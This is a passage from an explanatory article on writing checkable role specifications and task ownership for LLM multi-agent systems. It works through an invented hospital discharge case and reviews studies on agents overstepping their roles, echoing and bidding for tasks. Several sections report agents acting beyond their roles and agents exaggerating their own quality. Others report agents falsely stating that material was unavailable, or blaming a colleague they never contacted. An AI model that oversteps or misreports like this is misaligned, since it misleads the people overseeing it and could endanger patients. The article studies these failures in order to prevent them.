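- **The label.** *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers kept a false claim identical and changed only the role label attached to it. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected the claim moved by between 23 and 93 percentage points. So a few words about a role can change behaviour a great deal, but the test used one agent and didn't compare clear descriptions with vague ones.
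- **The presence of a role.** Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, enforced the separation between a planner, an executor and a verifier through the operating system. In a reanalysis of their runs, *Global Coherence* (2026) found that removing the planner lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points and removing the verifier by 11 to 12. The teams also differed in how much computation they used, and nobody varied the clarity of the roles.
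- **Deliberate errors.** Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, took successful runs and inserted errors, including departures from an assigned role. They kept only the runs that then failed. The result is a useful collection for training error detectors, but it can't show how often a departure causes a failure, let alone what causes the departure.

A study with "role clarity" in its title is also less relevant than it sounds. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, took the idea from research on human teams, where unclear and conflicting roles go with poorer performance. Their score, however, measures the agents' behaviour. It compares each agent's messages with every role description, and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1 for each agent:

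score = 1 / (1 + √Σ(p_ij − δ_ij)²)

Here p_ij is the share of agent i's behaviour that matches role j, and δ_ij is 1 for the agent's own role and 0 for any other. A team scores 1 when each agent's messages match only its own role. The researchers trained the models further on conversations in which the agents had kept to their roles, without rewriting any role description to make it clearer.

That training worked well, but raising the clarity score contributed little. With Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary further training cut the share of test cases with overstepping from 46.4 to 10.6 percent, while the clarity score stayed at about 0.53. Adding training to raise the score brought it to 0.91 but reduced overstepping only a little further, to 8.4 percent. With the Llama model, ordinary training alone reduced overstepping to zero.

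Measured rates of overstepping depend heavily on how researchers detect it. On the same collection of software tasks, with ChatDev and the same Qwen model, Zhou and colleagues recorded overstepping in 81 percent of tasks, and Yang and colleagues in 43 percent. Zhou and colleagues relied on a marker that the agents had to write to end a discussion, whereas Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge. Both figures are far above the 4 in 100 runs that MAST's judge recorded for ChatDev with a related Qwen model. A claim that some wording halves overstepping therefore means little unless the same detector was used to measure the rates with and without that wording.

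The wording of a role description probably affects how often agents leave their roles, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The case against overlapping roles rests more on logic than on experiments. If two agents can each issue a binding medicine list, they can issue different lists, even if they rarely do.

### Would better models remove the problem?

Some evidence suggests that more capable models would overstep their roles much less. GPT-5 echoed far less than GPT-4o in the same conversations. Yang and colleagues found that overstepping in ChatDev became more common as models got smaller, rising from 35.8 percent of tasks with a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 55.9 percent with the smallest model they tried. These models are all small by current standards, so it is unclear whether the trend continues among larger ones.

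Models also behave differently when given the same roles. Schreiber, White and Schmidt, in *The Multi-Persona Integration Pattern*, asked five models to answer one medical question as a general practitioner, a cardiologist, an endocrinologist and a nutritionist in turn. Four kept the specialists separate, but Meta's model merged them into a single voice. This is weak evidence because the test used only one scenario, and GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the models being compared.

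Shekkizhar and colleagues argue instead that echoing reflects a basic mismatch between model training, which is mostly for conversations with people, and what agents need when they talk to each other. They think neither prompts nor message formats will fully remove it. Extra reasoning barely reduced echoing, which supports their view. So does the low echoing rate of Llama-3.1-8B in the commercial domains. This small model kept to its role far better there than Gemini-2.5-Flash, so keeping to a role evidently depends on more than general ability.

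But their results don't show that the problem is permanent. GPT-5's rates of 2 to 10 percent suggest that training can greatly reduce echoing, and Zhou and colleagues' results with further training also suggest that it helps. Models probably improve at this when their developers train for it, not automatically as they become more capable.

Newer models have not eliminated these problems. The 2026 study of agents working for different organisations, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, still found disclosures and expired approvals.

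The make-up of a team also affects how well its agents keep to their roles. Maliha and colleagues found that, with role prompts alone, 72.6 percent of turns were consistent with the agents' roles when ten agents shared one model, compared with 69.7 percent when the ten used different models and 67.4 percent in a larger mixed team. A hospital that buys its agents from several suppliers could therefore see more drift than each supplier's own tests suggest.

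Even a model that follows every instruction perfectly needs instructions that clearly define each agent's role. A better model would be more likely to keep its role in a long conversation, and it might well infer that "support" does not include changing a warfarin dose. It could also detect that the Records and Medication agents had produced different lists and report the conflict, but someone at the hospital would still have to decide which agent's list takes precedence.

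## Writing a role specification that can be checked

A role specification is checkable if a reviewer who has only the specification and the trace can decide whether the agent followed each clause. "Support the patient with medicines" is not checkable because two reviewers could read the same message and disagree about whether it was support. "Send any question about changing a dose to the pharmacist" is much easier to check. The reviewer may still have to judge whether a question was about changing a dose, but can see from the trace whether the pharmacist received it.

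The "must" and "must not" rules in the hospital's first version leave out information an agent needs, such as which choices it can make alone and when its work is finished. A usable specification has eight parts.

| Part | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What the role is for |
| Owned tasks | The work this agent must complete |
| Decisions allowed | The choices it can make without asking |
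| Exclusions | The acts and decisions outside its role |
| Inputs and outputs | What it receives and what it must produce |
| Escalation | When to pass something on, and to whom |
| Stopping | When the work is finished |
| Precedence | Whose decision stands if two roles conflict |

### Gaia, an earlier way of defining roles

Most of these parts are older than language-model agents. *A Methodology for Agent-Oriented Analysis and Design* (Wooldridge, Jennings and Kinny, 1999) proposed designing a system of software agents as an organisation made up of roles. In this method, later named Gaia, role descriptions were for the software's designers, whereas today they often go straight into an agent's prompt.

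In the 1999 version, a role has responsibilities, permissions and protocols. Permissions list the information the role can read, change or generate. A protocol is a fixed pattern of interaction with another role. Its definition covers who starts it, who responds, and what information goes in and comes out. *The Gaia2JADE Process for Multi-Agent Systems Development* lists a fourth attribute, activities, which are what an agent does without involving another role.

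Responsibilities are of two kinds. A liveness responsibility is something the agent must bring about, and a safety responsibility is a condition it must maintain throughout. Wooldridge and his co-authors illustrate both with a CoffeeFiller, whose job is to keep an office coffee pot full. It must fill the pot whenever it is empty and let the workers know when there is fresh coffee (liveness), and the stock of coffee must never reach zero (safety). It can read whether the machine is full or empty, and it can change the recorded stock. The order of its work is written as a formula:

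CoffeeFiller = (Fill · InformWorkers · CheckStock · AwaitEmpty)^ω

The dots mean "followed by", and ω means that the cycle repeats forever.

In the eight-part specification, owned tasks correspond roughly to liveness responsibilities and exclusions to safety responsibilities. Owned tasks are harder to check than exclusions because, without a deadline, an agent that has not yet done a task might still do it, so a reviewer cannot be sure that it has failed. Every owned task in the hospital's specification therefore needs a time limit or an event by which the agent must have done it.

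Gaia is less useful for specifying which decisions an agent may make, because its permissions cover only information. Wooldridge and colleagues acknowledged that they would need a richer model of resources. They also did not intend the method for systems whose agents have truly conflicting interests.

### The Patient-message agent's new role

A replacement for the Patient-message agent's faulty draft, invented like the rest of the case, might read as follows.

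| Part | Patient-message agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Help the patient understand and follow the discharge plan that the physician signed |
| Owned tasks | Explain the signed plan before the patient leaves. Answer or escalate each message from the patient within 15 minutes |
| Decisions allowed | Choose the wording and order of an explanation. Choose which escalation rule fits a message |
| Exclusions | State no dose. Do not advise the patient to start, stop, skip or repeat a medicine. Do not interpret a test result. Do not change the plan |
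| Inputs | The signed plan, the patient's messages and replies from staff |
| Outputs | Messages to the patient, and escalations that include the patient's exact words |
| Escalation | Send a question about changing a dose to the pharmacist. If the patient reports bleeding, send the hospital's standard emergency message and alert the physician. Send a question about a test result to the physician. If none of these rules clearly fits, and the plan has no answer or an exclusion forbids giving it, send the message to the pharmacist |
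| Stopping | Stop when the physician has closed the case and a person has answered every escalation |
| Precedence | No instruction from another agent can lift an exclusion. Report any such instruction to the physician |

The signed medicine list contains the doses, so software attaches it to the explanation and the agent writes only the text around it. Escalations include the patient's exact words because a summary might leave out something important. For example, "patient asks about warfarin dose" would not mention that the patient has already taken half a tablet.

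The "decisions allowed" row keeps the role from becoming too narrow. Without it, a cautious agent might ask the pharmacist to approve every sentence.

### A question the rule doesn't fit

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a practitioner can't tell from a system's architectural specification alone which of MAST's 14 failure modes the system is most likely to have. The same is probably true of a role specification, so the hospital should test its own on awkward cases before using it.

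Suppose the patient writes in the evening to ask how much warfarin to take tonight. The physician has already prescribed the dose, and the agent has it in the signed plan. The patient isn't asking to change the dose, so the rule about dose changes doesn't apply. But the agent isn't allowed to state a dose, so the message goes to the pharmacist under the last escalation rule. This is safe, but the patient may wait hours for a dose that is already in the plan, and the pharmacist will receive a lot of these questions.

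The hospital could let the agent repeat a dose that the physician has prescribed. This would be faster, but the agent might copy the dose wrongly. The exclusion would also be much harder to check, because software could no longer block every message that contains a dose. It would have to work out which medicine and which day the dose was for, since warfarin doses can differ from day to day.

A better solution is for the agent to request the signed medicine list and for software to send the patient the latest version. The patient then gets the answer at once without the agent writing a dose.

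This doesn't work if the patient asked that morning whether to take less warfarin and the pharmacist has not yet replied. The signed list still has the original dose, so sending it would amount to telling the patient to take the full amount while the pharmacist is considering that very question. The hospital therefore needs to add two rules:

- If the patient asks what dose is prescribed, have the software send the signed medicine list.
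- If a question about the same medicine is still open, send the new question to the pharmacist instead, marked urgent.

The pharmacist's reply may contain a dose, which the agent can't reword, so the software should deliver the reply unchanged, under the pharmacist's name.

### Deciding which role prevails

The precedence row covers only the Patient-message agent. If the orchestrator instructs this agent to tell the patient how much warfarin to take, the agent must refuse and report the instruction. But if the orchestrator's specification requires every agent to follow its instructions, the two specifications contradict each other, and neither looks wrong when read alone.

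Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Organisational Abstractions for the Analysis and Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, argued that such constraints don't fit easily into the definitions of single roles. Their examples include an office clerk who can't contradict a manager and a conference where nobody may review their own paper. "Author" and "reviewer" are both legitimate roles, but one agent can't hold both for the same paper. They proposed writing these constraints separately, as organisational rules, and Zambonelli and colleagues later extended Gaia with organisational concepts of this kind.

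The hospital should therefore keep one shared list of precedence rules and refer to it from every role. It could begin with these:

- The physician's decision prevails on treatment, including over the pharmacist's advice.
- The Medication agent's list of current medicines prevails over the Records agent's until the physician signs a final list.
- The orchestrator decides the order of the work, but it can't change what a role excludes.

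These rules assign precedence by subject. A ranking by seniority would be shorter, but it would let the orchestrator overrule the Medication agent about medicines just because the orchestrator is more senior.

The decision that prevails can still be wrong. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* cites 2025 research on debating agents in which pressure to agree could suppress a correct minority view. A precedence rule should settle which decision the agents act on without deleting the objection. If the Records agent has evidence that the patient still takes a medicine missing from the Medication agent's list, the physician needs to see that evidence before signing.

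### Duties as IF–THEN rules

*A Self-Evolving LLM Agent Framework for Role-Based Norm Compliance in Healthcare* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states the duties of simulated hospital staff as "IF condition THEN duty" rules. For example, a trainee must not change a patient's medication without explicit confirmation from the senior doctor, and an administrator must not give clinical advice.

The Patient-message agent's rules fit the same form:

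- IF the patient asks about changing a dose, THEN send the question to the pharmacist.
- IF the agent writes to the patient, THEN the text contains no dose.
- IF a message has waited 15 minutes without an answer, THEN escalate it.

A reviewer can then check separately whether the condition arose and whether the agent did its duty. This matters when counting failures, because a hundred conversations in which nobody asked about a dose provide no evidence that the agent would send such a question to the pharmacist.

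Each rule also has a severity from 1 to 5. In the rubric that Ruan and colleagues used, a mildly ambiguous sentence rates 1 or 2, unclear guidance about a medicine rates 3, and acting beyond the role or failing to escalate a danger sign rates 4 or 5. They define compliance over a whole conversation as:

C = 1 − (1/T) × Σ ℓ(t)

T is the number of steps in the conversation, and ℓ(t) is the loss at step t. The loss combines the rules broken at that step and may weight them by severity. If the agent breaks no rules, C is 1.

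The formula doesn't specify how to scale the severities. Suppose the hospital divides each one by 5, so that the worst violation has a loss of 1. If the Patient-message agent sends 20 messages and one recommends a dangerous dose, C is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. Five slightly unclear messages out of 20, each with a loss of 0.2, also give 0.95. In a conversation of 100 messages, the same dangerous advice would give 0.99. This average is useful for comparing two versions of an agent, but it can make a message that harms a patient hard to notice, so the hospital should count violations of severity 4 and 5 separately.

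### Testing the rules on simulated staff

Ruan and colleagues tested their approach on three simulated tasks. In a medication review, a doctor agent questioned a patient agent about symptoms and side effects, then proposed a plan. In emergency triage, a doctor and a nurse decided how urgent a case was, while an administrator tracked beds and scans. In discharge planning, a senior doctor worked with a ward nurse and a trainee.

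Ruan and colleagues compared four versions of the agents. The plain version had only a role prompt, and another added the IF–THEN rules to that prompt. In a "reflection" version, the system reviewed each conversation for broken rules and edited the prompt before the next one. The full version also kept a memory of earlier conversations and checked whether an agent's communication style had drifted from its profile. They also describe a memory-only version but give no results for it.

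The table gives the violation rate, followed by a risk score that also takes account of severity. Lower is better for both.

| Version | Medication review | Emergency triage | Discharge planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt only | 0.50 / 8.78 | 0.29 / 3.67 | 0.31 / 6.67 |
| Rules added to the prompt | 0.35 / 6.78 | 0.47 / 4.00 | 0.31 / 7.00 |
| Reflection | 0.36 / 5.78 | 0.24 / 3.78 | 0.21 / 5.00 |
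| Full version | 0.27 / 6.00 | 0.13 / 1.11 | 0.15 / 3.50 |

Adding the rules to the prompt improved medication review, made triage worse and barely changed discharge planning. Ruan and colleagues suspect that a long list of rules can overload the model.

The full version had the lowest violation rate in all three tasks. It also did best on a separate score for whether the doctor agent acted within its professional role. That score rose from 0.56 with the plain version to 0.83 with the full version in the medication review, from 0.72 to 0.91 in triage and from 0.85 to 0.89 in discharge planning. With only the rules added, the scores were 0.74, 0.64 and 0.85, in the same order.

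The researchers also scored coordination, the quality of the relationship and signs of trust, each from 1 to 10. In discharge planning, the full version scored 7.25 on all three, while the plain version scored between 5.44 and 5.89.

The full version did not always score best. In the medication review, the reflection version had a slightly lower risk score (5.78 against 6.00) and a slightly higher trust score (6.89 against 6.78). It also stayed closer to the doctor agent's established way of communicating, with a distance of 0.77 against 0.88. Ruan and colleagues think the full version may have broken fewer rules there, but more seriously.

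These differences may be mostly noise. The paper doesn't report how many conversations produced each figure, but the judge gave whole-number scores and most of the averages are multiples of one ninth, rounded (such as 6.22, 5.89 and 7.11). This suggests about nine conversations for each version and task. If so, the gap in risk between 6.00 and 5.78 is a total of two severity points across all nine conversations.

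The scoring has other weaknesses. The same model, Alibaba's qwen-plus, played the agents and judged them. The main text describes several judgements of each conversation, but the appendix lists only one. One person trained in clinical communication checked a sample, and the paper describes their agreement with the judge as "moderate to strong" without giving a figure. The results are an encouraging sign that revising prompts after failures helps in simulations, but they aren't evidence about real patients, and Ruan and colleagues don't claim they are.

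### Rewriting ChatDev's roles

Cemri and colleagues tried a simpler change on ChatDev, the simulated software company. Its chief product officer had been ending discussions with the chief executive too early, so they set out to let only senior agents end a discussion. They rewrote the role prompts to give the chief executive the authority to make final decisions and end conversations, and to specify who the programmer, reviewer and tester reported to. The new prompts also told the tester to check special cases, not just superficial ones.

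Some of the changes turned abilities into duties. The code reviewer's old prompt began by describing how it "can help programmers" assess code, while the new one made reviewing code and finding bugs its "primary responsibility".

In a separate version, they changed the workflow. ChatDev's stages had run once in a fixed order, but now the work could go back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied all the reviews, or it reached a maximum number of rounds.

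They tested the versions on 32 small programming tasks, such as writing a two-player chess game, and on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of programming problems.

| Version of ChatDev | 32 programming tasks | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% (8 tasks) | 89.6% |
| Rewritten roles | 34.4% (11 tasks) | 90.3% |
| Changed workflow | 40.6% (13 tasks) | 91.5% |

The system solved three more tasks with the rewritten roles than it did originally, and five more with the changed workflow. Cemri and colleagues call their improvements statistically significant, but report significance tests only for another system. Even if the system still solved every task it had solved before, three more tasks are weak evidence that the rewritten roles helped. If three results change by chance, all three will change in the same direction one time in four. For five results, this happens one time in sixteen.

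The experiment also changed several things at once, so the gain could have come from clearer authority or stricter testing. Success meant that the program worked, whether or not the product officer left the final decision to the chief executive. The five rewritten prompts in the paper include the chief executive's right to end a discussion, but none of them forbids another agent from ending one, and the product officer's prompt is not among them. A hospital that copies this approach should state both which agent may take an action and which agents may not.

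The other system was a pair of agents that solved maths problems, built with AG2, a toolkit for connecting agents. Cemri and colleagues ran each version six times on 200 exercises. A clearer prompt with a section on verifying the answer raised accuracy from 84.75 to 89.75 percent with GPT-4, and from 84.25 to 89.00 percent with GPT-4o. They also split the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. That version reached 85.50 percent with GPT-4, which was not a significant gain, and 88.83 percent with GPT-4o.

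Cemri and colleagues conclude from their failure counts that changing the workflow helped more than changing the prompts in both systems. The ChatDev success rates somewhat support this, but in AG2 the improved prompt was at least as accurate as the new set of roles.

### What software can check

An engineer might object that even a well-written prompt can't enforce anything. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, ChatDev had to write a version of the word game Wordle and produced a program with a fixed list of words. They then added an explicit instruction not to use a fixed word bank, and ChatDev used one again. Adding the rules to the prompt in the triage task worked no better.

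A specification is still needed, even though the objection is right about prompts, because software that blocks a message needs a rule to apply and someone has to write that rule. Ruan and colleagues describe a checker that would enforce rules by rejecting or repairing any reply that breaks one. According to their appendix, however, the experiments ran without any such repair, so their results compare ways of prompting and don't measure how much enforcement would add.

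Most of the Patient-message agent's clauses have one part that the hospital can check with software and another that needs judgement.

| Clause | Software can check | Needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| State no dose | Whether the agent's text contains an amount, such as "5 mg" or "half a tablet" | Whether "take the same as last week" counts as a dose |
| Send dose-change questions to the pharmacist | Whether a message reached the pharmacist with the patient's exact words | Whether the patient was asking about a change |
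| Answer or escalate within 15 minutes | The time of each message | Whether the reply answered the question |
| Do not interpret a test result | Whether the text contains a result | Whether "nothing to worry about" refers to the result |
| Stop only when the work is finished | Whether the case is closed and every escalation has a reply | Whether the reply settled the problem |
| No agent can lift an exclusion | Whether a blocked message stays blocked when the orchestrator insists | Whether an instruction conflicts with the role |

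Ruan and colleagues divide their rules similarly, with fixed checks for clear-cut rules and a model judge for the rest. One of their clear-cut examples is "do not promise unavailable resources". Software can easily look up whether a bed is available, but it may not recognise "we'll find you somewhere" as a promise.

Software should check for doses before a message goes out, because finding one in the trace the next day is too late for the patient. The check will make mistakes. For example, a simple search for amounts would block the harmless message "drink 200 ml of water with the tablet". The software should send blocked messages to the pharmacist so that the patient still gets a reply.

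The search would also miss some dangerous messages. If a patient asks about taking less warfarin and the agent replies "yes, a little less should be fine", the search finds nothing because the reply contains no amount. Yet the agent has broken two rules, by giving advice about a dose and by not sending the question to the pharmacist. A stricter rule could catch this reply by holding any message that mentions warfarin or answers a message that does. The pharmacist would then have to read far more messages, most of them harmless, but that may well be worth the time for a medicine as risky as warfarin. For other medicines, the hospital could use a second model to flag suspicious messages and have a person read a sample of the ones it didn't flag.

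## Giving every task exactly one owner

A hospital can write a sound specification for each agent and still have no agent assigned to act on the culture result. Reviewing the roles one at a time won't reveal this, because no single role is wrong. The coverage test compares the roles with the work by listing the tasks and checking that each has exactly one owner. A task with no owner is a gap, and a task with two or more is an overlap.

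### Owners, contributors and reviewers

A task's owner is the one agent or person answerable for completing it. Others may contribute to the task or review it without owning it.

Project managers often record these differences in a responsibility assignment matrix, or RACI matrix. Each row is a task and each column is a person. A letter in the cell shows whether that person is Responsible for doing the work, Accountable for its completion, Consulted beforehand or Informed afterwards. Several people can share the other letters, but the usual rule allows only one A per task, so the coverage test counts the A's in each row.

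RACI has no letter for someone who checks finished work, so the hospital should list reviewers separately. The letters also work poorly as instructions for an agent, because "responsible" and "accountable" mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. An instruction such as "This task is yours until the physician signs the list" is clearer. An agent can own a task only in this practical sense, and the hospital and its staff remain legally responsible.

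### Counting the owners in the hospital draft

The second column below combines the faulty draft roles with the Results agent's duty to list pending tests. The case is still invented.

| Task | Owners in the draft | Corrected owner | Contributors and reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarise the stay | Records agent | Records agent | Physician reviews |
| 2. Reconcile the medicines | Records agent, Medication agent | Medication agent | Records agent supplies the admission list, physician signs the final one |
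| 3. Check for interactions | Medication agent | Medication agent | Pharmacist reviews |
| 4. List the pending results | Results agent | Results agent | Physician reviews |
| 5. Book the blood test | Scheduling agent | Scheduling agent | Medication agent reports the interaction |
| 6. Act on the culture result | None | Physician who signed the discharge | Results agent forwards the result, pharmacist advises |
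| 7. Explain the plan | Patient-message agent | Patient-message agent | Physician signs the plan |
| 8. Answer or escalate questions | Patient-message agent | Patient-message agent | Pharmacist and physician answer escalations |

The draft has eight tasks and eight assignments, so a manager who compared only the totals would miss that task 2 has two owners and task 6 has none. Counting the owners of each task reveals both mistakes. Software can do this count and prevent a discharge from starting until every task has exactly one owner.

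In the corrected version, the Records agent labels its list "taken before admission" and copies the Medication agent's list into the summary. This removes the overlap while keeping the Records agent's information.

For the culture result, "the physician" is too vague because hospital physicians work in shifts. The table should name the physician who signed the discharge and a deputy for when that physician is off duty. The task still has one owner as long as only one of them is on duty for the case at a time.

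### Whether the owner can do the task

An owner must also be able to get the information and tools that the task needs. This second test finds problems that counting misses.

The physician can prescribe a different antibiotic, but the culture result may go to the inbox of a ward the patient has left. So the physician needs the Results agent to forward the result, along with the current medicine list and a way to reach the patient. The Medication agent can read both of the hospital's medicine lists, but neither shows whether the patient took the painkiller at home, so it needs the Patient-message agent to ask the patient.

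Testing what an agent can do is more reliable than asking it. In one run recorded by Shekkizhar and colleagues, only one agent had web access. When its built-in browsing tool failed, it told the others that it could not look anything up. A direct request from the command line would have worked, but the agent never tried one, and the team failed the task. Before the system goes live, the hospital should have each agent use a test record to carry out every operation its tasks require.

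An orchestrator can fail this test too, if it owns a whole job but can't see what the job depends on. *On the Reliability of LLM Orchestration Under Horizontal Knowledge Partitioning* (Osama, Ehab and AbuElkheir) studied this with a logic puzzle about the residents, colours, pets and drinks of four houses. Three agents held two clues each. For example, one knew that Alice lives in the red house, and another knew that David doesn't live in the first house. A language model acting as planner chose which agent to ask next. It could see a summary of the deductions so far, but not the clues.

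| The three agents | Result | Rounds | Actions justified by the agent's own clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, clues in plain language | Solved | 48 | 88.9% |
| Language models, clues in logical notation | Solved | 40 | 81.0% |
| Logic programs | Stalled | 31 | 100% |

The language models ruled out possibilities when their own clues didn't justify doing so, 4 times with plain language and 12 times with logical notation. The logic programs couldn't rule out possibilities without justification, and the planner kept sending them similar queries until the run stopped.

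Yet the agents can solve the puzzle without overstepping their roles. Each step needs only one agent's clues and the facts already shared, so a planner that asked in a sensible order should have been able to finish. Osama and colleagues also blame the planner. They tested only one small puzzle, mostly with single runs, so the result is only a warning. They claim in their introduction that extra checks led the rule-bound team to a correct solution, but their results include no such run.

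If the hospital's agents keep strictly to their roles, the orchestrator will need to track what information each agent has and which findings depend on others. Otherwise, a patient's discharge could stall even though every task has an owner.

### What a table made in advance misses

The corrected table passes the coverage test, but the blood test result still has no owner, because the count covers only tasks that someone has listed.

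One way to find missing tasks is to ask, for each task, who uses its output and what they do next. The booking leads to a test, the test gives a result, and someone has to decide whether the result changes the warfarin dose. The hospital should add that decision to the table, with the physician as owner. Asking the same questions would probably reveal other missing tasks, such as telling the family doctor about a new dose.

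Some tasks can't be listed in advance because they arise only during the run. If the patient reports a rash, for example, someone has to decide whether it is an allergic reaction to the antibiotic. Finished tasks may also have to be reopened. If the culture leads to a different antibiotic, the interaction check has to be done again. Reopened tasks keep the same owners, but the orchestrator needs an instruction to reopen tasks like this one whenever a prescription changes.

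A task's owner can also fail. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) proposes that agents report failures in fixed categories so that software can choose the response. The software would retry after a lost connection, use a different agent when a capability is missing, and escalate a breach of policy. If the booking system rejects the Scheduling agent's login, for example, repeating the request won't help. An agent that crashes may report nothing, so the orchestrator also has to check each task against its deadline.

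*COALESCE* (2025) distinguishes assigning tasks in advance from assigning them during a run, and describes the second approach as more robust. A hospital needs to assign the known parts of a discharge in advance, so that staff can review the owners before any patient is involved, but its system also needs a way to find owners for the remaining tasks during a run.

### The orchestrator as owner of last resort

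The simplest remedy is to make the orchestrator the owner of any task that has no other owner. Every task that someone notices then has an owner.

But the orchestrator may be the wrong agent to do the work. If it owns the culture result by default, an instruction to "complete the task" could lead it to recommend a new antibiotic, which is the physician's decision. The rule should make the orchestrator responsible for finding an owner. Its task is finished when a suitable agent or person has taken on the work, and it has no authority to do the work itself.

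### Bidding for tasks

Agents can also compete for unassigned work. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed a bidding system for networks of computers long before language models. It works as follows:

1. The computer with a task, called the manager, announces it. The announcement describes the task briefly, lists the conditions a bidder must meet, specifies what a bid must contain and sets a deadline.
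2. Idle computers that meet the conditions can bid.
3. The manager chooses a bid and sends the winner, called the contractor, the details of the task.
4. The contractor does the work and reports back. It can also divide the task and announce the parts, becoming the manager of those.

Smith's example is a network that tracks vehicle traffic. A manager without sensors announces a task that only computers with sensors in a certain area can take. Each bid lists the bidder's position and sensors, and the manager picks a set of bidders that covers the area.

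The manager must still monitor the work and can announce the task again if a contractor fails. This resembles the difference between A and R in RACI. The protocol also includes a version of the second test. A bidder can state what it still needs to do the task, such as a procedure, but only if that can be sent in a message. A sensor can't be sent, so having one must be a condition of bidding. In the hospital, an agent can be sent the medicine list, but it must already have the authority to prescribe.

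A task may attract no bids because every computer is busy, because those available prefer other work, or because none can do it. Smith lets the manager ask which reason applies. If all are busy, the manager can wait and try again. If none is eligible, it may loosen the conditions, and it can also do the task itself. Loosening the conditions or doing the task itself would be dangerous for the culture result. None of the five agents can prescribe, and the orchestrator must not drop the requirement that the bidder be able to prescribe to get a bid.

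*Multi-Agent Scheduling with LLM-Assisted Contract Net Negotiation for Stream Processing* (2026) adapts the protocol to share computing work among agents that use language models. A bidder can revise or withdraw a provisional offer as it learns more about the task. If no workable offer arrives, the system postpones the task or sends it to the cloud. Postponement may be acceptable for some computing jobs, but not when an infected patient is on the wrong antibiotic.

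Bids from language models are also harder to judge than a list of sensors because, as *COALESCE* points out, these agents' skills are often qualitative and their results vary. In the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a bid gives an estimated completion time, a confidence level and the resources required.

Prakash simulated what happens if some agents exaggerate. Three of ten agents overstated their quality enough to have the highest claims in the group. Choosing the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality. In variations on the simulation, trusting the claims did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 settings, mainly those where at least 30 percent of agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount.

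A small test with real Claude models supports this only weakly. Over ten tasks, trusting the claims scored 8.90 out of 10, and choosing at random scored 9.30. But choosing by verified quality also scored 9.30, and Claude Sonnet was both the judge and one of the candidates.

The hospital's agents have no obvious reason to compete for work, though a supplier might overstate what its product can do. If the hospital uses bidding, the bids should contain facts that software can check, such as an open appointment or a working login. Bidding is probably not worth the trouble for five agents with known roles. Smith's protocol also includes a simpler option, the directed contract, in which the manager sends the task straight to a suitable computer, which can refuse and give a reason.

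### Published descriptions of skills

To send a task directly, the orchestrator has to know which agent can do it. Agents from different suppliers can publish this information through A2A, an open standard that Google launched in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, its first stable version came out in March 2026. Each agent has an "agent card" with details that the A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* guide lists, including the agent's address, its security requirements and a description of each skill with examples. Other agents read the card to decide whether to send that agent a task.

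A card describes what an agent can do but not what it must do. Two agents can both advertise "medication review", and neither card shows which one owns the patient's medication list. A directory of cards therefore helps with finding candidates but can't replace the ownership table.

Agents are also more likely to miss what they need when the list of descriptions is long. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Lost in Implicit Routing*, studied this with skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can open when needed. They gave agents 82 tasks with the right skills installed, then added irrelevant ones. With no irrelevant skills, the agents opened 73.6 percent of the skills they needed. With 1,000 added, they opened only 27.4 percent, and in about half of the runs they opened none.

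When asked only to choose skills from the larger list, the same models picked 73.9 percent of the right ones. So they could usually recognise a relevant skill but often failed to look for it while doing the task. The length of the list was not the main problem, because replacing the irrelevant entries with meaningless placeholders of about the same length raised the share opened from 18.6 to 63.9 percent on a ten-task subset.

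Success rates fell much less, from 51.6 to 38.6 percent of tasks, because capable models sometimes managed without the skills.

This evidence concerns skills rather than agents, and the orchestrator chooses among only five agents, far fewer than 1,000 skills. Adding ten irrelevant skills lowered the share opened by only about six percentage points. Still, it seems sensible for the orchestrator to choose an owner in a separate step before the work begins. Liu and colleagues warn that a choice made in advance can leave out something the agent needs later, so the orchestrator should be able to choose again.

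Descriptions can also be too short. *SkillRouter* (2026) tested methods for finding the right skill among about 80,000. Removing the skills' full instructions and leaving only names and descriptions reduced performance by 37 to 44 percentage points. This suggests that the hospital orchestrator should read full role specifications, including the exclusions, before it assigns an unexpected task.

### Agents that don't ask

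A directory helps only if agents consult it. In the legal scenarios that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, a lead agent prepared a document while two to four specialists held some of the material. The lead could look up and message the specialists but often contacted none of them. In one review of an employee handbook, the lead reasoned that neither colleague had requested the memo, so it had no reason to write to them. The finished work still scored 0.87 out of 1.

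Whether leads contacted specialists depended heavily on how the researchers worded the task. Leads usually wrote to specialists if the assignment named the documents the specialists held, but were much less likely to if they had to notice for themselves that something was missing. In one exception, a lead saw that its assignment mentioned eight documents but its folder contained only four, and it asked a colleague about the rest without prompting. The general finding seems well supported, but agents can evidently look for missing material themselves.

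Some leads went further and reported documents as unavailable without asking for them. One lead wrote in a report on zoning rules that the relevant extracts from the local ordinance had not been supplied, although the only other agent in the team had them. The lead relied instead on another document's account of the rules and scored 0.91. In a customer-service case, a coordinator blamed a marketing agent for not issuing a record but had never sent that agent a message.

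A reader can't tell such a report from a true one. If the Medication agent writes "admission list not provided", the physician may assume that the list doesn't exist and sign without it. The hospital can reduce this risk with two changes:

- Each task states where its inputs are, for example "get the admission list from the Records agent". The agent then doesn't have to work out whom to ask.
- No agent may report something as missing until it has asked the listed holder. The report must include whom it asked, when, and what the reply was.

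Software can check the second rule by looking for the request in the trace. Neither change helps when the agent needs information the designers didn't anticipate. In that case, the agent has to be able to find out who holds the information by asking the orchestrator.

### Escalating to a person

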